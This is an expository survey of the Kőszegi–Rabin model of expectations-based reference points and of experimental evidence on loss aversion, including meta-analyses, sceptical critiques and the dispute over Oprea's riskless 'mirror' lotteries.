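A decision-maker may not know in advance which options she will face, as when a shopper does not know the price. Her plan then specifies a choice for each possible situation. Her reference point is the distribution of outcomes that results from the plan and the probabilities of the situations. The plan is a personal equilibrium if, given that reference point, she would want to follow it in every situation that might arise.

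### Buying shoes

The main example in the 2006 paper is a woman deciding whether to buy a pair of shoes. Suppose the shoes are worth $100 to her in consumption utility, each dollar is worth a dollar, η = 1 and λ = 3. (Kőszegi and Rabin set the value of the shoes at $1, but the scale makes no difference.)

Suppose first that she knows the price p in advance. If she expects not to buy, buying would give her 100 − p in consumption utility, a gain of another 100 from getting the shoes, and a loss of 3p from spending the money. The total is 200 − 4p, against zero for not buying, so she sticks to her plan unless the price is below $50. If she expects to buy, buying brings no gain or loss and gives her 100 − p. Not buying would mean a loss of 300 from going without the shoes and a gain of p from keeping the money, so she buys at any price up to $200.

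At every price between $50 and $200, both plans are self-fulfilling. If she expects to have the shoes, she will pay $150 for them rather than suffer the loss of going without, and if she expects not to have them, she will turn them down at $60. In the lecture notes *Expectations-Based Reference Points*, Sarver (2024) gives the lowest and highest such prices in general as (1 + η)/(1 + ηλ) and (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η) times the value of the shoes.

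In the preferred equilibrium, however, she compares 100 − p with zero and plans to buy only if the price is below $100, as would a person with no gain–loss utility. Kőszegi and Rabin prove more generally that, under the straight-line version of μ, a person who knows her options, each with a certain outcome, prefers the plan with the highest consumption utility. An outcome she fully expects produces no gain or loss, so its utility is just m(c). An uncertain plan produces gains and losses of equal size and likelihood, and since the losses weigh more, it does worse on average than the best certain plan. She will also carry out the plan with the highest consumption utility, because abandoning it would both lower her consumption utility and inflict a loss.

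So without surprises, loss aversion would not show in this woman's choices, and an economist could correctly infer her wants from her purchases by the ordinary method. But this result complicates Kőszegi and Rabin's explanation of the endowment effect. A subject who receives a mug and may swap it for a pen has the same two options as one who receives a pen and may swap it for a mug, and O'Donoghue and Sprenger point out that the preferred equilibrium is therefore the same for both. The model predicts the effect only if, before learning of the swap, subjects had come to expect to keep what they had, or if ownership somehow leads them to one of several self-fulfilling plans.

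Uncertainty about the price changes her behaviour. Suppose there is a chance q that the shop will give her the shoes free, and that otherwise she expects a price too high to consider. To her surprise, the price turns out to be something in between, p. Buying now gives her

100 − p + (1 − q) × 100 − 3p.

The third term is her gain relative to the possibility of having no shoes, and the last is her loss relative to paying nothing, which she expected in either case. Not buying gives her −300q, the loss of shoes that she had some hope of getting. She buys if

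p ≤ 50 + 50q.

With almost no chance of free shoes, she will pay up to $50. With a 40% chance she will pay up to $70, and as q approaches 1 the most she will pay approaches $100. Kőszegi and Rabin call this increase the attachment effect.

Now suppose instead that she was certain of buying at a low price e, and the shop asks for p. Buying gives her 100 − p − 3(p − e), and not buying gives her e − 300. She buys if

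p ≤ 100 + 0.5e.

If she expected to pay $40, she will pay as much as $120, more than the shoes are worth to her. If she expected to pay $10, she will pay at most $105, since any given price seems like a bigger overcharge. Because of this comparison effect, lower expected prices can reduce what she will pay, contrary to the law of demand. For any fixed expectation, she is still less willing to buy at higher prices.

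A car dealer may promise a very low price and raise it once the customer has set her heart on the car. The promise makes her want the car (attachment), but it also makes the final price look worse (comparison). Kőszegi and Rabin suppose that dealers have learned how much they can raise the price.

The two effects also matter for measuring people's preferences. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, a standard laboratory procedure, a subject states the most she would pay for a good. The experimenter then draws a price at random and sells her the good at that price if it is no higher than her stated limit. Under the standard theory, she should state her true value regardless of which prices could be drawn. In the Kőszegi–Rabin model, the possible prices help form her expectations and so change her answer. Others had already found that the method fails in practice, and Kőszegi and Rabin add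 that it also fails in theory.

A shopper may even be worse off for having the chance to buy. Suppose the price will be either zero or $50, with equal chances. She will certainly take free shoes, so she expects to own a pair with a probability of at least one half. By the attachment formula she will then pay up to $75, so planning to buy only when the shoes are free is not something she can stick to. Her only personal equilibrium is to buy at both prices. On average this gives her 100 − 25 = 75 in consumption utility. Against that, there is a one-in-four chance that she pays $50 and compares it with paying nothing, and a one-in-four chance that she pays nothing and compares it with paying $50. Together these are worth ¼ × 50 − ¼ × 50λ, so her utility from the plan is

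75 − 12.5(λ − 1).

With λ at 3 that is 50, and she is glad of the chance to buy. With λ at 9 it is −25, and she would be better off if the shop had no shoes to sell. She would prefer never to buy, but she cannot make herself expect that. Sarver notes that such a shopper might choose to stay at home. The break-even point is a λ of 7, which corresponds to a visible ratio of 4 to 1, so at these prices the problem does not arise for most people. Its cause applies more widely. Once she is in the shop, she takes her expectations as given and ignores that her own buying habits created them.

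### Risks that surprise, risks that people plan for

In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin applied the model to money gambles. Someone faces an even chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. Whether she buys the insurance depends on what she expected beforehand. The table gives her utility in each case, again with η = 1 and λ = 3.

| What she had expected | Buys insurance | Runs the risk |
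|---|---|---|
| To pay nothing | −220 | −200 |
| To buy the insurance | −55 | −90 |
| To run the risk | −115 | −100 |

If the risk comes as a surprise, she refuses the insurance, because the premium is a certain loss of $55. If she had planned to insure, she does so, because she already counts the premium as spent and only the gamble can produce a loss. If she had planned to run the risk, she keeps to that plan too, because she already expects that she may have to pay $100. Kőszegi and Rabin call this last pattern an endowment effect for risk. Both plans are personal equilibria, and she prefers the plan to insure, which gives a utility of −55, against −100 for running the risk. The bet from the previous section works the same way. Offered an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11, she would accept if she had expected to, but her preferred plan is to refuse until the prize reaches $20.

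Kőszegi and Rabin then distinguish decisions people make at the last moment from decisions they commit to early. Someone offered insurance at the counter of a ski-rental shop may have had a plan, but her expectations are already fixed when she chooses. If she insures her house for the coming year, her expectations will have adjusted to the decision long before any loss occurs. For early commitments, they introduce choice-acclimating personal equilibrium, in which the person picks the option with the highest U(F|F) and need not consider whether she would stick to it.

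Commitment makes her more cautious. At a premium of $80, she would be better off insured (−80 against −100). But if she arrived at the counter expecting to pay $80, going uninsured would be more attractive (−40 against −80), so she would not follow through on a plan to insure. She will pay up to $100 if she can commit in advance, but without commitment she can follow through only if the premium is no more than about $67.

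Kőszegi and Rabin's 2007 paper also answers Rabin's calibration theorem by attributing caution about small sums to gain–loss utility and caution about large sums to consumption utility. They illustrate this with a person who has about $1 million, logarithmic consumption utility and a gain–loss function with diminishing sensitivity. The table shows her planned choices when she faces no other risk. Its last column gives the coefficient of relative risk aversion that an economist would infer from each choice by assuming she maximises expected utility of final wealth.

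| Even chance of | What she would pay for certainty | Inferred risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| $999,900 or $1,000,100 | $48 | 11,389 |
| $990,000 or $1,010,000 | $757 | 15 |
| $500,000 or $1,500,000 | $138,502 | 1.04 |

The same preferences produce all three rows, but an economist using the wrong formula would infer a different set of preferences from each. The decision-maker's expectations matter least for the largest gamble. If the choice is a surprise, the amount she would pay to avoid that gamble varies only between about $128,000 and $136,000 across the expectations they tried. For the smallest gamble, the amount changes sign. If she had been sure of $1,000,100, someone would have to pay her about $33 to give the gamble up.

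But if the same person also faces an unavoidable risk of up to $100 either way, she will pay only about $8.50 to escape the smallest gamble, down from $48. With a background risk of up to $1,000, she will pay only 56 cents. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their theory, like earlier ones, therefore depends on narrow bracketing.

### News about later consumption

Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, moved the source of gains and losses from outcomes to changes in beliefs. A person's utility in period t is now

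u_t = m(c_t) + Σ γ_{t,τ} n(F_{t,τ} | F_{t−1,τ}), summed over τ = t, t + 1, …, T.

F_{t−1,τ} is what she believed last period about her consumption in period τ, and F_{t,τ} is what she believes now. The weight γ is 1 for news about today's consumption and at most 1 for news about later periods. If γ is zero for all later periods, only today's outcome produces gains and losses, as in the earlier papers.

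A person compares her old and new beliefs by rank, the worst outcome with the worst and so on up to the best. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, she had an even chance of spending 0 or 100 minutes with Johnny Depp, and now has an even chance of 20 or 80. She feels a gain of 20 minutes in the worse outcome and a loss of 20 in the better one. The older method of comparing every new outcome with every old one would not work here, because she would feel gains and losses even when her beliefs had not changed.

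One consequence is that people should dislike information that arrives in pieces. Good news followed by bad news leaves a loss-averse person worse off than no news, even if she ends up believing what she believed at the start. Suppose a good outcome next period is as likely as a bad one, and she can get an early signal that is right with probability q. She wants the signal only if

γ < 2(q − ½).

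If γ is one half, she wants the signal only if it is right more than 75% of the time. If the signal is always right, she wants it whenever γ is below 1, because bad news hurts less when it comes early. Kőszegi and Rabin knew of no experiment that asked people directly whether they dislike piecemeal news, but they cite laboratory experiments in which investors bet less when they see every result.

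The model also covers saving. Suppose a woman plans to spend the same amount this year and next. If she moves a dollar from next year to this one, she gets a pleasant surprise now, with weight η, and bad news about next year, with weight γηλ. When γλ is below 1 (for example, when λ is 3 and γ is below one third), the surprise outweighs the bad news and she overspends, without being impatient in the usual sense. She spends all of a small windfall at once, and after a small unexpected loss she puts off the cuts. Uncertainty about her wealth can make the overspending worse, because a vague plan sets no clear limit on her spending. Risk in next year's income instead makes her save more, since a loss hurts less when she has more to spend.

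The 2009 model also handles background risk better than the 2007 model. Winning $11 today raises every possible level of a person's future wealth by $11, however widely those levels are spread, so she feels it as a pure gain, and she likewise feels losing $10 as a pure loss. She can therefore refuse the small bet despite the risks to her job, house and pension, provided those risks are not resolved at the same time. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that some narrow bracketing reflects a preference about news rather than a mistake. Such preferences cannot explain all of it, because the Londoners in Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiment who chose a dominated pair of gambles gave up ten pence in every outcome, and no preference about news would favour having ten pence less.

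### How much freedom the theorist keeps

Kőszegi and Rabin hoped to come close to a theory with no adjustable parts once μ is known. Their model greatly reduces the theorist's freedom, but much of what remains comes from timing. The reference point consists of expectations formed after the person first focused on the decision, and nobody observes that moment. If the shopper who finds the shoes at $90 first thought about them on seeing the price tag, she faces a known price and buys. If she had spent the week thinking about a 20% chance of getting them free, she would pay at most $60 and walks out. An economist who sees only whether she bought could choose whichever history fits. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that this choice requires judgement in each application.

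The theorist must also judge what counts as a separate good. Someone expecting six ounces of one premium orange juice would presumably swap it for eight ounces of another if she could barely tell them apart. If the two juices counted as separate goods, the model with its usual parameters would predict that she refuses. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that the model should treat as separate the experiences that people feel as distinct, which is sensible but still leaves the theorist to decide which experiences those are.

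The modeller must also choose whether to treat a decision as a surprise, planned or committed, and the model is solved differently in each case. O'Donoghue and Sprenger worry about this flexibility and observe that applied economists most often use the version for committed decisions because it is the easiest to work with, even where it does not fit. Kőszegi and Rabin have a reasonable answer in principle. The versions predict different choices, so researchers can use data to tell them apart, and a limited set of choices in well-chosen situations is enough to recover both m and μ, which fixes the predictions for all other gambles. However, this procedure depends on an experimenter who controls what people expect.

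Rational expectations is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because the shopper has to know the distribution of prices, predict her own response to each price, and work out which plans she would abandon. Kőszegi and Rabin defend it as a disciplined first step and add that their utility function would work with any other theory of beliefs. O'Donoghue and Sprenger defend it better by pointing out that if people could hold any expectations they liked, the theorist would have another free parameter. But people underestimate how quickly they will get used to a change, which is evidence against the assumption. Someone who makes this mistake does not see that she could avoid disappointment by expecting less, so she will be less cautious than the model implies. For this reason, and because of narrow bracketing, Kőszegi and Rabin trust their predictions about behaviour more than their conclusions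 about welfare, and think true welfare is probably closer to plain consumption utility.

### Several equilibria

A theory that allows someone either to buy or to refuse the same shoes at $60 predicts very little, so its predictions depend heavily on the rule that people choose their preferred equilibrium. The rule is plausible for someone who makes a plan, but less so for someone who comes to expect a purchase because a salesman keeps talking as if she had already made it. She may well pay $150. Kőszegi and Rabin's main results hold for both personal equilibrium and preferred personal equilibrium, but the result about certainty holds only for the latter.

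It was also unclear for some time whether such equilibria exist in realistic financial markets. Carassus and Rásonyi (2025), in *On the existence of personal equilibria*, prove that they do for an investor who trades over several periods in a market where she cannot hedge every risk. A preferred equilibrium also exists, although nobody knows whether it is unique. The proof needs a smooth gain–loss function, without the kink at zero that makes people refuse small favourable bets, so it covers a milder form of loss aversion than the one in the shoe example. Carassus and Rásonyi leave the kinked case to later work.

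### Choosing the worse gamble

In the committed version of the model, a person can even choose an option that is plainly worse. O'Donoghue and Sprenger compare a certain $10 with a gamble that pays $10 nine times in ten and $20 otherwise. The gamble never pays less and sometimes pays more. Yet with η = 1 and λ = 3 its utility is 11 − 0.9 × 2 = 9.2, so a person who has to commit in advance takes the certain $10, because the small chance of $20 makes the likely $10 a disappointment. Similarly, she would commit to paying $105 to avoid a 60% chance of losing $100, since running that risk has a utility of −108.

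Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, found exactly when this happens. With η set to 1, the committed version never favours a dominated gamble if λ lies between 0 and 2, but for any other λ it sometimes does. Many applications use a λ of 2 or more. A λ of 2 corresponds to a visible ratio of only 1.5 to 1, so the usual two-to-one estimate of loss aversion implies a λ above 2.

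Kőszegi and Rabin noticed this possibility and defended it. They note that a prisoner with a slim chance of release may suffer more than one with none, and that some experimental subjects have valued a gamble at less than its worst prize. They also see it as an extreme form of the caution that leads people to buy expensive warranties. They add that diminishing sensitivity weakens the effect, and that people who don't foresee their own disappointment will not act on it. The problem does not arise in the planned or surprise versions, where the reference point is already fixed when the person chooses, so more money is always better. The defence makes sense as an account of how hope can hurt, but it is much harder to believe that anyone would turn down the extra chance of $20. An economist who uses the committed version with the usual λ has to accept that people would.

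Keeping λ between 1 and 2 avoids this but raises another difficulty. Masatlioglu and Raymond prove that anyone with such a λ chooses exactly like someone who has no reference point and misweights probabilities instead. A person with λ at 2 values an even chance of $100 at $25, and so does a person with straight-line utility who squares the probability of winning. Choices between committed gambles therefore cannot reveal whether someone dreads disappointment or is pessimistic about odds. Masatlioglu and Raymond also show that the straight-line version has a calibration problem much like the one Rabin found in expected utility. They conclude that the remedy must be a curved gain–loss function, which Kőszegi and Rabin had already used in their table of three gambles.

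Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, avoids the calibration problem by letting the weight on losses shrink as the outcomes of a gamble spread further apart, so refusing a small bet no longer commits a person to refusing a huge one. The reference point is the level that maximises a particular function of the gamble, not an equilibrium of expectations, so there is no need to choose among self-fulfilling plans. The result holds only within a restricted class of preferences, and the shrinking weight is one of the axioms. Charles-Cadogan does not claim to replace Kőszegi and Rabin's model, and the theory does not repair it. Because the reference point depends only on the current gamble, what a person expected last week does not affect what she will accept today.

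## Experiments with gambles on how strong and how common loss aversion is

Several predictions of the Kőszegi–Rabin model depend on the size of λ, including whether a person would ever choose a plainly worse gamble. If λ is below 1, a person weighs gains more heavily than losses and accepts bets that a loss-averse person would refuse.

Economists usually measure λ with mixed gambles, which combine a possible gain with a possible loss, because choices among gains alone or losses alone do not depend on it. In this section, λ means the ratio an observer infers from choices over mixed gambles, not the λ in the Kőszegi–Rabin model.

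### From a switching point to λ

Suppose an experimenter shows a woman a list of coin-flip bets. She would lose $10 on tails in every bet, and the prize for heads rises by $2 from one bet to the next. She refuses the early bets and starts accepting when the prize reaches $20. If she is indifferent at $20, and her utility is a straight line on each side of zero, then ½ × 20 = ½ × λ × 10, so her loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is 2.

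The answer changes if her utility is curved or if she misweights probabilities. In *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) give the general formula for a bet with gain G and loss L:

λ = (w₊ / w₋) × (u(G) / u(L)),

where w₊ and w₋ are the weights she puts on the chances of winning and losing, and u describes how the value of a gain or loss grows with its size. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that u(x) is x to the power 0.88, and that people treat a 50% chance as about 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss. With their curvature the woman's λ falls from 2 to 1.84, and with their probability weights as well it falls to 1.70. Nothing about her choices has changed.

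If the experimenter lets gains and losses have different powers, the result also depends on the unit of money. With a power of 0.8 for gains and 1 for losses, the woman's switching point in dollars gives 20^0.8 / 10, or 1.10, which makes her slightly loss averse. In cents it gives 2,000^0.8 / 1,000, or 0.44, which makes her strongly loss-tolerant. Many researchers use the same power for gains and losses to avoid this problem.

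The choice of bets matters at least as much as the formula. A study can find that a person would risk $12 to win $10 only if it offers her that bet. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* that an earlier survey of the general population, which reported a median λ of 2.38, offered 56 gambles, none of which would lose money on average.

Lopsided lists also make careless answers look like loss aversion. In *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) describe a list of four investments, each with an even chance of gaining $100 and with possible losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. The usual scoring calculates λ by dividing the gain by the smallest loss the person refuses. Refusing everything gives a λ of 10, refusing all but the first investment gives 4, and only accepting all four gives a λ below 1. People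 who picked their switching points at random would have an average λ above 3.

People also compare each bet with the others on offer. *The attention–aversion gap*, by Lejarraga, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues, describes an experiment by Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart in which loss aversion appeared when gains ranged up to $40 and losses up to $20, but disappeared when both ranged up to $20. Carelessness cannot be the whole explanation, because other versions of the experiment produced the reverse of loss aversion. If people judge a $10 loss by its rank among the losses they have seen, λ partly depends on which bets the experimenter offers, and no one set of bets is obviously the right one.

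### Estimates of the average

Economists most often quote an estimate of loss aversion of 2.25, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper. It is the median for 25 graduate students at elite universities on the American west coast, who answered questions about hypothetical gambles over three sessions. The paper gave no measure of how much the students differed. Finance researchers still use 2.25 in their simulations, although some have complained about relying on one small study.

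The finished version of the meta-analysis, by Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), gives a much broader estimate, based on 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. These date from 1992 to 2017 and come from laboratory experiments, surveys, stock prices and television game shows. Their mean is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Reassuringly, few of the study features that could be compared made much difference to the mean, but comparing studies would not reveal a bias that most of them share, such as one caused by a lopsided list.

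According to the 2021 working paper, 94% of the estimates are above 1. Each estimate typically summarises a whole sample, so this is not the share of people who are loss averse. Averaging ratios also pushes the result upward. Zeif and Yechiam imagine one person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and another who weighs gains twice as heavily as losses. The two people's λs are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though their attitudes are equally strong in opposite directions.

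Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Stewart reached a much lower figure, 1.31, in a 2018 meta-analysis. They obtained the raw choices from experiments with mixed gambles and fitted the same model to all of them, with equal curvature for gains and losses, rather than collecting published λs. Few researchers had made such data available, so the analysis covers only 19 estimates from 17 articles, of which six showed statistically significant loss aversion. The two figures differ partly because they cover different studies and partly because the larger analysis accepted each team's definition of λ and choice of model. The smaller analysis is more consistent but less representative of the literature. Neither can remove the effect of the original experimenters' choice of bets.

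An earlier meta-analysis of 109 estimates from studies of how shoppers choose between brands found a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between studies. The unpublished studies it included found less loss aversion than the published ones, which suggests that the published literature overstates it somewhat.

With straight-line utility, a person with a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.31 will risk $100 on a coin toss for a prize of $131, while one with a coefficient of 1.955 wants $196. Both would turn down Rabin's coin toss to lose $10 or win $11. In the Kőszegi–Rabin model with η = 1, the two coefficients correspond to λ values of 1.62 and 2.91, and only the higher one leads to the dominated choices that Masatlioglu and Raymond identified.

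### People who weigh gains more than losses

Most of these studies used students, and Chapman and colleagues found that students are unusual. They surveyed three representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in total, with real money at stake, and gave very similar surveys to students at the University of Pittsburgh. The simplest question, which Rabin had suggested, was whether people would accept an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12 rather than take nothing. The bet loses a dollar on average, so anyone who accepts it seems to weigh gains more than losses. The researchers also asked 87 economists and other experts to predict the answers.

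| Choice | US sample | Students | Experts' average forecast for US sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of +$10 or −$12, rather than nothing | 60% | 28% | 30% |
| Even chance of $15 or nothing, rather than a sure $5.90 | 39% | 49% | 56% |

The experts' 31% prediction for the students on the first question was almost exactly right, but they were badly wrong about everyone else. Only one in ten of the experts would have taken the bet themselves.

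The second row rules out the simplest explanation for the first, that ordinary Americans like gambling with survey money. When no loss was possible, they were more cautious than the students, and 61% of them gave up $1.60 on average to avoid the risk. Random answers do not explain the first row either, since they would produce 50%, not 60%.

Chapman and colleagues then estimated each person's λ with a procedure that chooses each question based on the earlier answers. The procedure started from the assumption that people are considerably loss averse, so any bias from this assumption would have made people look more loss averse. In the three representative surveys, it classified 57%, 47% and 55% of people as loss-tolerant, meaning that their λ was below 1. Among students, the shares were 32%, 22% and 16%. In the main sample, 31% of people under 35 with a college education, the group most like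 students, were loss-tolerant. In eleven earlier studies that reported individual results, the average share of loss-tolerant people was 33%.

People who scored high on tests of cognitive ability were more likely to be loss averse, and people who scored low were more likely to be loss tolerant. People with higher ability usually make choices closer to expected value, and they did so here in bets with no losses. When losses were possible, both groups departed from expected value, in opposite directions.

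The estimates also seem to measure something lasting, as they were about as stable over time as the procedure's measures of risk aversion and patience. Loss-tolerant people reported holding a larger share of their assets in stocks, gambling more recently, having fewer financial assets in total, and suffering more financial shocks. Measures of risk aversion mostly did not predict these outcomes. The direction of causation is unclear from the survey, because people who have just had a financial shock may be drawn to gambles that could undo it.

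The losses came out of money the researchers had provided, which may have made participants more tolerant of them. Chapman and colleagues tested a model that assumed participants knew they could not lose more than they had received, and it fitted the choices very poorly. Under other assumptions about the reference point, they still found far more loss-tolerant people than earlier studies had. The next section covers how loss-tolerant people react when an experimenter changes their expectations.

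Business owners are at the other extreme. *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (2026) reports interviews with owners and managers in a competitive industry, where a run of losses can close a firm. Of these, 74% had a λ above 1 and 30% had one above 3. People with more experience in the market were more loss averse, whereas experienced traders in the sports-card market showed less of an endowment effect. Repeated exposure to losses may make owners more sensitive to them, as the title suggests, or the owners who took more chances may have gone out of business.

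The same study examined thousands of staffing decisions in a retail chain. Managers' choices implied strong loss aversion overall, stronger loss aversion on slow days with small management teams, and none on busy days. The absence of loss aversion on busy days is hard to reconcile with a λ that stays fixed for each manager.

### The sceptics

Some psychologists go further and doubt that loss aversion is a general tendency. The best-known statement of this view is *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (Gal and Rucker, 2018), which Collins (2019) assesses in *The case against loss aversion*. Gal and Rucker accept that losses outweigh gains in some settings, but conclude from their review that, on balance, losses have no more impact than gains. They object that researchers treat loss aversion as the rule and explain away failures to find it, usually by saying that the person had not really seen the outcome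 as a loss.

Gal and Rucker's main argument about gambles is that inertia can look like loss aversion. An experimenter typically offers a bet that the subject can accept or reject, and rejecting it leaves everything as it was. Someone who refuses may dislike the possible loss, or may see no reason to act. When subjects have to choose between two options, such as $0 for certain and an even chance of winning or losing $10, little loss aversion appears unless the stakes are large. Gal and Rucker also gave people a choice between a certain return of 3% and a risky investment with an average return of zero, and 80% put at least some money into the risky one. This is weaker evidence against loss aversion than it appears, because a person who weighs gains and losses equally should also put everything into the certain 3%. Explaining the result requires a taste for gambling or variety, whether or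 not people are loss averse.

Eldad Yechiam and Guy Hochman reviewed 24 studies of symmetric bets, in which a person is as likely to win a sum as to lose it, and found that subjects were loss averse on average in only four. In 13 of the 24, subjects learned the odds by trying the options repeatedly, and none of those 13 showed loss aversion. Yechiam also reviewed the research from the 1970s that Kahneman and Tversky had cited in 1979, and concluded that they had overinterpreted it. Eyal Ert and Ido Erev found that loss aversion tends to appear when the safe option is the status quo, when the stakes are high or the numbers look large, when the list includes contrasting bets, and when the experiment is long and gives no feedback. Loss aversion disappeared when they removed these features.

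Kellen Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 that loss aversion is "alive and well", even for small sums. They gave a very large sample of people a list of coin tosses, each with a €6 prize and with losses rising from €2 to €7, along with hypothetical investments. The average λ was above 1 in all their studies of risky choices, and above 2.25 in most. People with a higher λ also showed a larger endowment effect, which suggested that one trait contributed to both.

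Zeif and Yechiam repeated this experiment online with hypothetical stakes. With the original bets, only 23% of 400 people accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6, and the average λ was 1.46. Part of that average came from showing the losses in ascending order, since λ averaged 1.59 for people who saw them that way and 1.32 for people who saw the same bets shuffled. They then gave 401 new people a balanced list, with a $6 prize and losses from $4 to $8 in random order. Of these people, 51% accepted the $6 bet, and the average λ was 0.92. It was 1.00 when the options were "accept" and "reject", and 0.84 when people chose between the bet and $0, so the status quo mattered a little, as Gal and Rucker would expect.

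Five studies with balanced lists and 2,001 people found no loss aversion for small sums, slight loss aversion for losses averaging $40 (an average λ of 1.16), and moderate loss aversion at $100 (1.54). Loss aversion correlated weakly with the endowment effect.

This shows convincingly that the design used by Mrkva and colleagues inflates λ, but not that nobody is loss averse about small sums. An acceptance rate of 51% would result if everyone were indifferent, but also if half of people were loss averse and half loss-tolerant, as Chapman and colleagues found. The idea that nobody is loss averse also does not fit the students in Rotterdam from the section on Rabin's theorem, 88% of whom refused to risk €10 for €11. They faced a single bet, and careless answers would have moved the refusal rate towards 50%. However, students seem to be more loss averse than other people, and refusing was also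 the status quo for them.

The dependence of λ on stakes is a problem for the usual form of prospect theory, which applies the same λ to small and large losses. Collins makes this point against defenders who limit their claims to large stakes. But it does little to help expected utility. A λ of 1.54 at $100 is enough to make a person refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110, and by Rabin's theorem, that refusal also has absurd implications under expected utility.

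Lejarraga and colleagues partly reconcile the conflicting evidence on loss aversion. They recorded what people looked at while choosing between gambles and found that participants put more effort into losses than gains, even when their choices showed no loss aversion. On this view, people attend to threats in general, and whether they avoid them depends on their circumstances. A person can therefore sincerely report that losses hold her attention more than gains and still accept a fair bet.

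### Riskless copies of risky bets

Everyone in the dispute so far assumes that refusing a good bet reveals some attitude to losses, however strong or common that attitude is. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this assumption by removing the risk.

Participants saw 100 boxes containing sums of money. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, it opened all 100 and paid the average of their contents. If 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 are empty, the lottery is a 90% chance of $25, and the mirror pays $22.50 for certain. The two look almost the same on the screen and take the same arithmetic to value. Since a mirror involves no risk, a participant's attitude to risk cannot justify valuing it at anything other than the average.

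In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors in random order. For each one, they worked down a list of choices, and they had a 20% chance of being paid for one of their choices. Two tasks measured loss aversion. In these, half of the boxes contained a fixed loss of $10 or $15, and the other half contained a gain that rose by $2 from row to row. Participants chose the row at which they began to prefer the boxes to nothing.

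The lottery version of this is the woman's list from the start of the section. The mirror version pays the average of the boxes for certain, so the decision is very easy once one understands it. With half the boxes at −$10 and half at +$18, the average is $4, and anyone who refuses the mirror turns down a certain $4, yet many people refused. The lotteries gave estimates of λ between 1.5 and nearly 2, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors.

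Eight of the other ten tasks tested the fourfold pattern, which has been central to prospect theory since 1992. People value unlikely gains and likely losses as if they enjoyed risk, and likely gains and unlikely losses as if they disliked it. Economists usually attribute this pattern to probability weighting, but it was 97% as strong in the mirrors, which have no probabilities to weight.

Participants who showed more of these patterns when valuing lotteries also showed more when valuing mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed the patterns in lotteries alone, the result expected if attitudes to risk were the cause. Changing the way participants stated their values altered the results about four times as much as removing the risk did. Oprea concludes that people use shortcuts because lotteries are hard to value, and that these shortcuts produce much of what economists have taken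 for attitudes to risk and loss.

The evidence is weaker for loss aversion than for the fourfold pattern. In a separate group of 113 students who faced stakes five times as large, apparent loss aversion in mirrors was 54% as strong as in lotteries. Suppose the errors in mirrors also affect lotteries and simply add to a person's real attitude. Subtracting them would then reduce a λ of 1.5 to 2 in the main sample to about 1.1 to 1.2, but would leave almost half of the students' loss aversion.

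### The dispute over confusion

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025 and concluded that the experiment had confused participants. Simonsohn summarised the main findings on the blog Data Colada. Before the valuations, participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about its mirror, and 75% of them got at least one wrong. Among those who answered all eight correctly, the median valuation of a mirror was its true average, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory.

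They also looked for answers that make no sense under any theory, such as paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance. In Oprea's data, 21% of participants gave such answers, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

This kind of confusion can produce the choices that prospect theory predicts. A person who has stopped paying attention tends to switch near the middle of the list. For a 10% chance of $25, the correct value of the mirror is $2.50, which is close to the bottom of the list, so she will overvalue it. For a 90% chance, it is $22.50, which is close to the top, so she will undervalue it. She produces this fourfold pattern with both lotteries and mirrors. In July 2025, Wu (2025) circulated the abstract of a revised version in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*. The abstract attributes the apparent loss aversion and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors to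 the same cause. Zeif and Yechiam make the same argument about lopsided lists in a different experiment.

Oprea (2025) answered in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before going on, and their error rate fell sharply from one question to the next, so most of those who made mistakes at first probably understood the task by the time the real tasks began. He also showed that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among people who made no mistakes on the questions, average valuations of mirrors still differed from the true value in the direction prospect theory predicts in all ten tasks, and the correlation with lottery valuations was about as strong as before. About three quarters of the valuation errors were in that direction.

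Both descriptions of the error-free group are correct. Its typical member valued mirrors correctly but not lotteries, while a sizeable minority made mistakes with mirrors that were large enough to move the average. The typical member responded to risk, and this is the better evidence on whether people who understand a bet do so. The minority's mistakes are evidence that even careful people can show prospect-theory patterns for reasons other than risk. Three quarters of the errors ran in one direction, but this is weaker evidence because, for most of these prospects, the list has more room for errors on that side.

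In a shorter reply to Data Colada, Oprea accepts that what Simonsohn calls measurement error can produce the patterns, and says that the mirrors were meant to measure it. He and his critics still disagree about whether older experiments contained as much of this error, and the critics have the better evidence. If nonsensical answers were several times as common in Oprea's data as in earlier studies, the share of loss aversion that he attributes to shortcuts cannot be assumed to hold in those studies.

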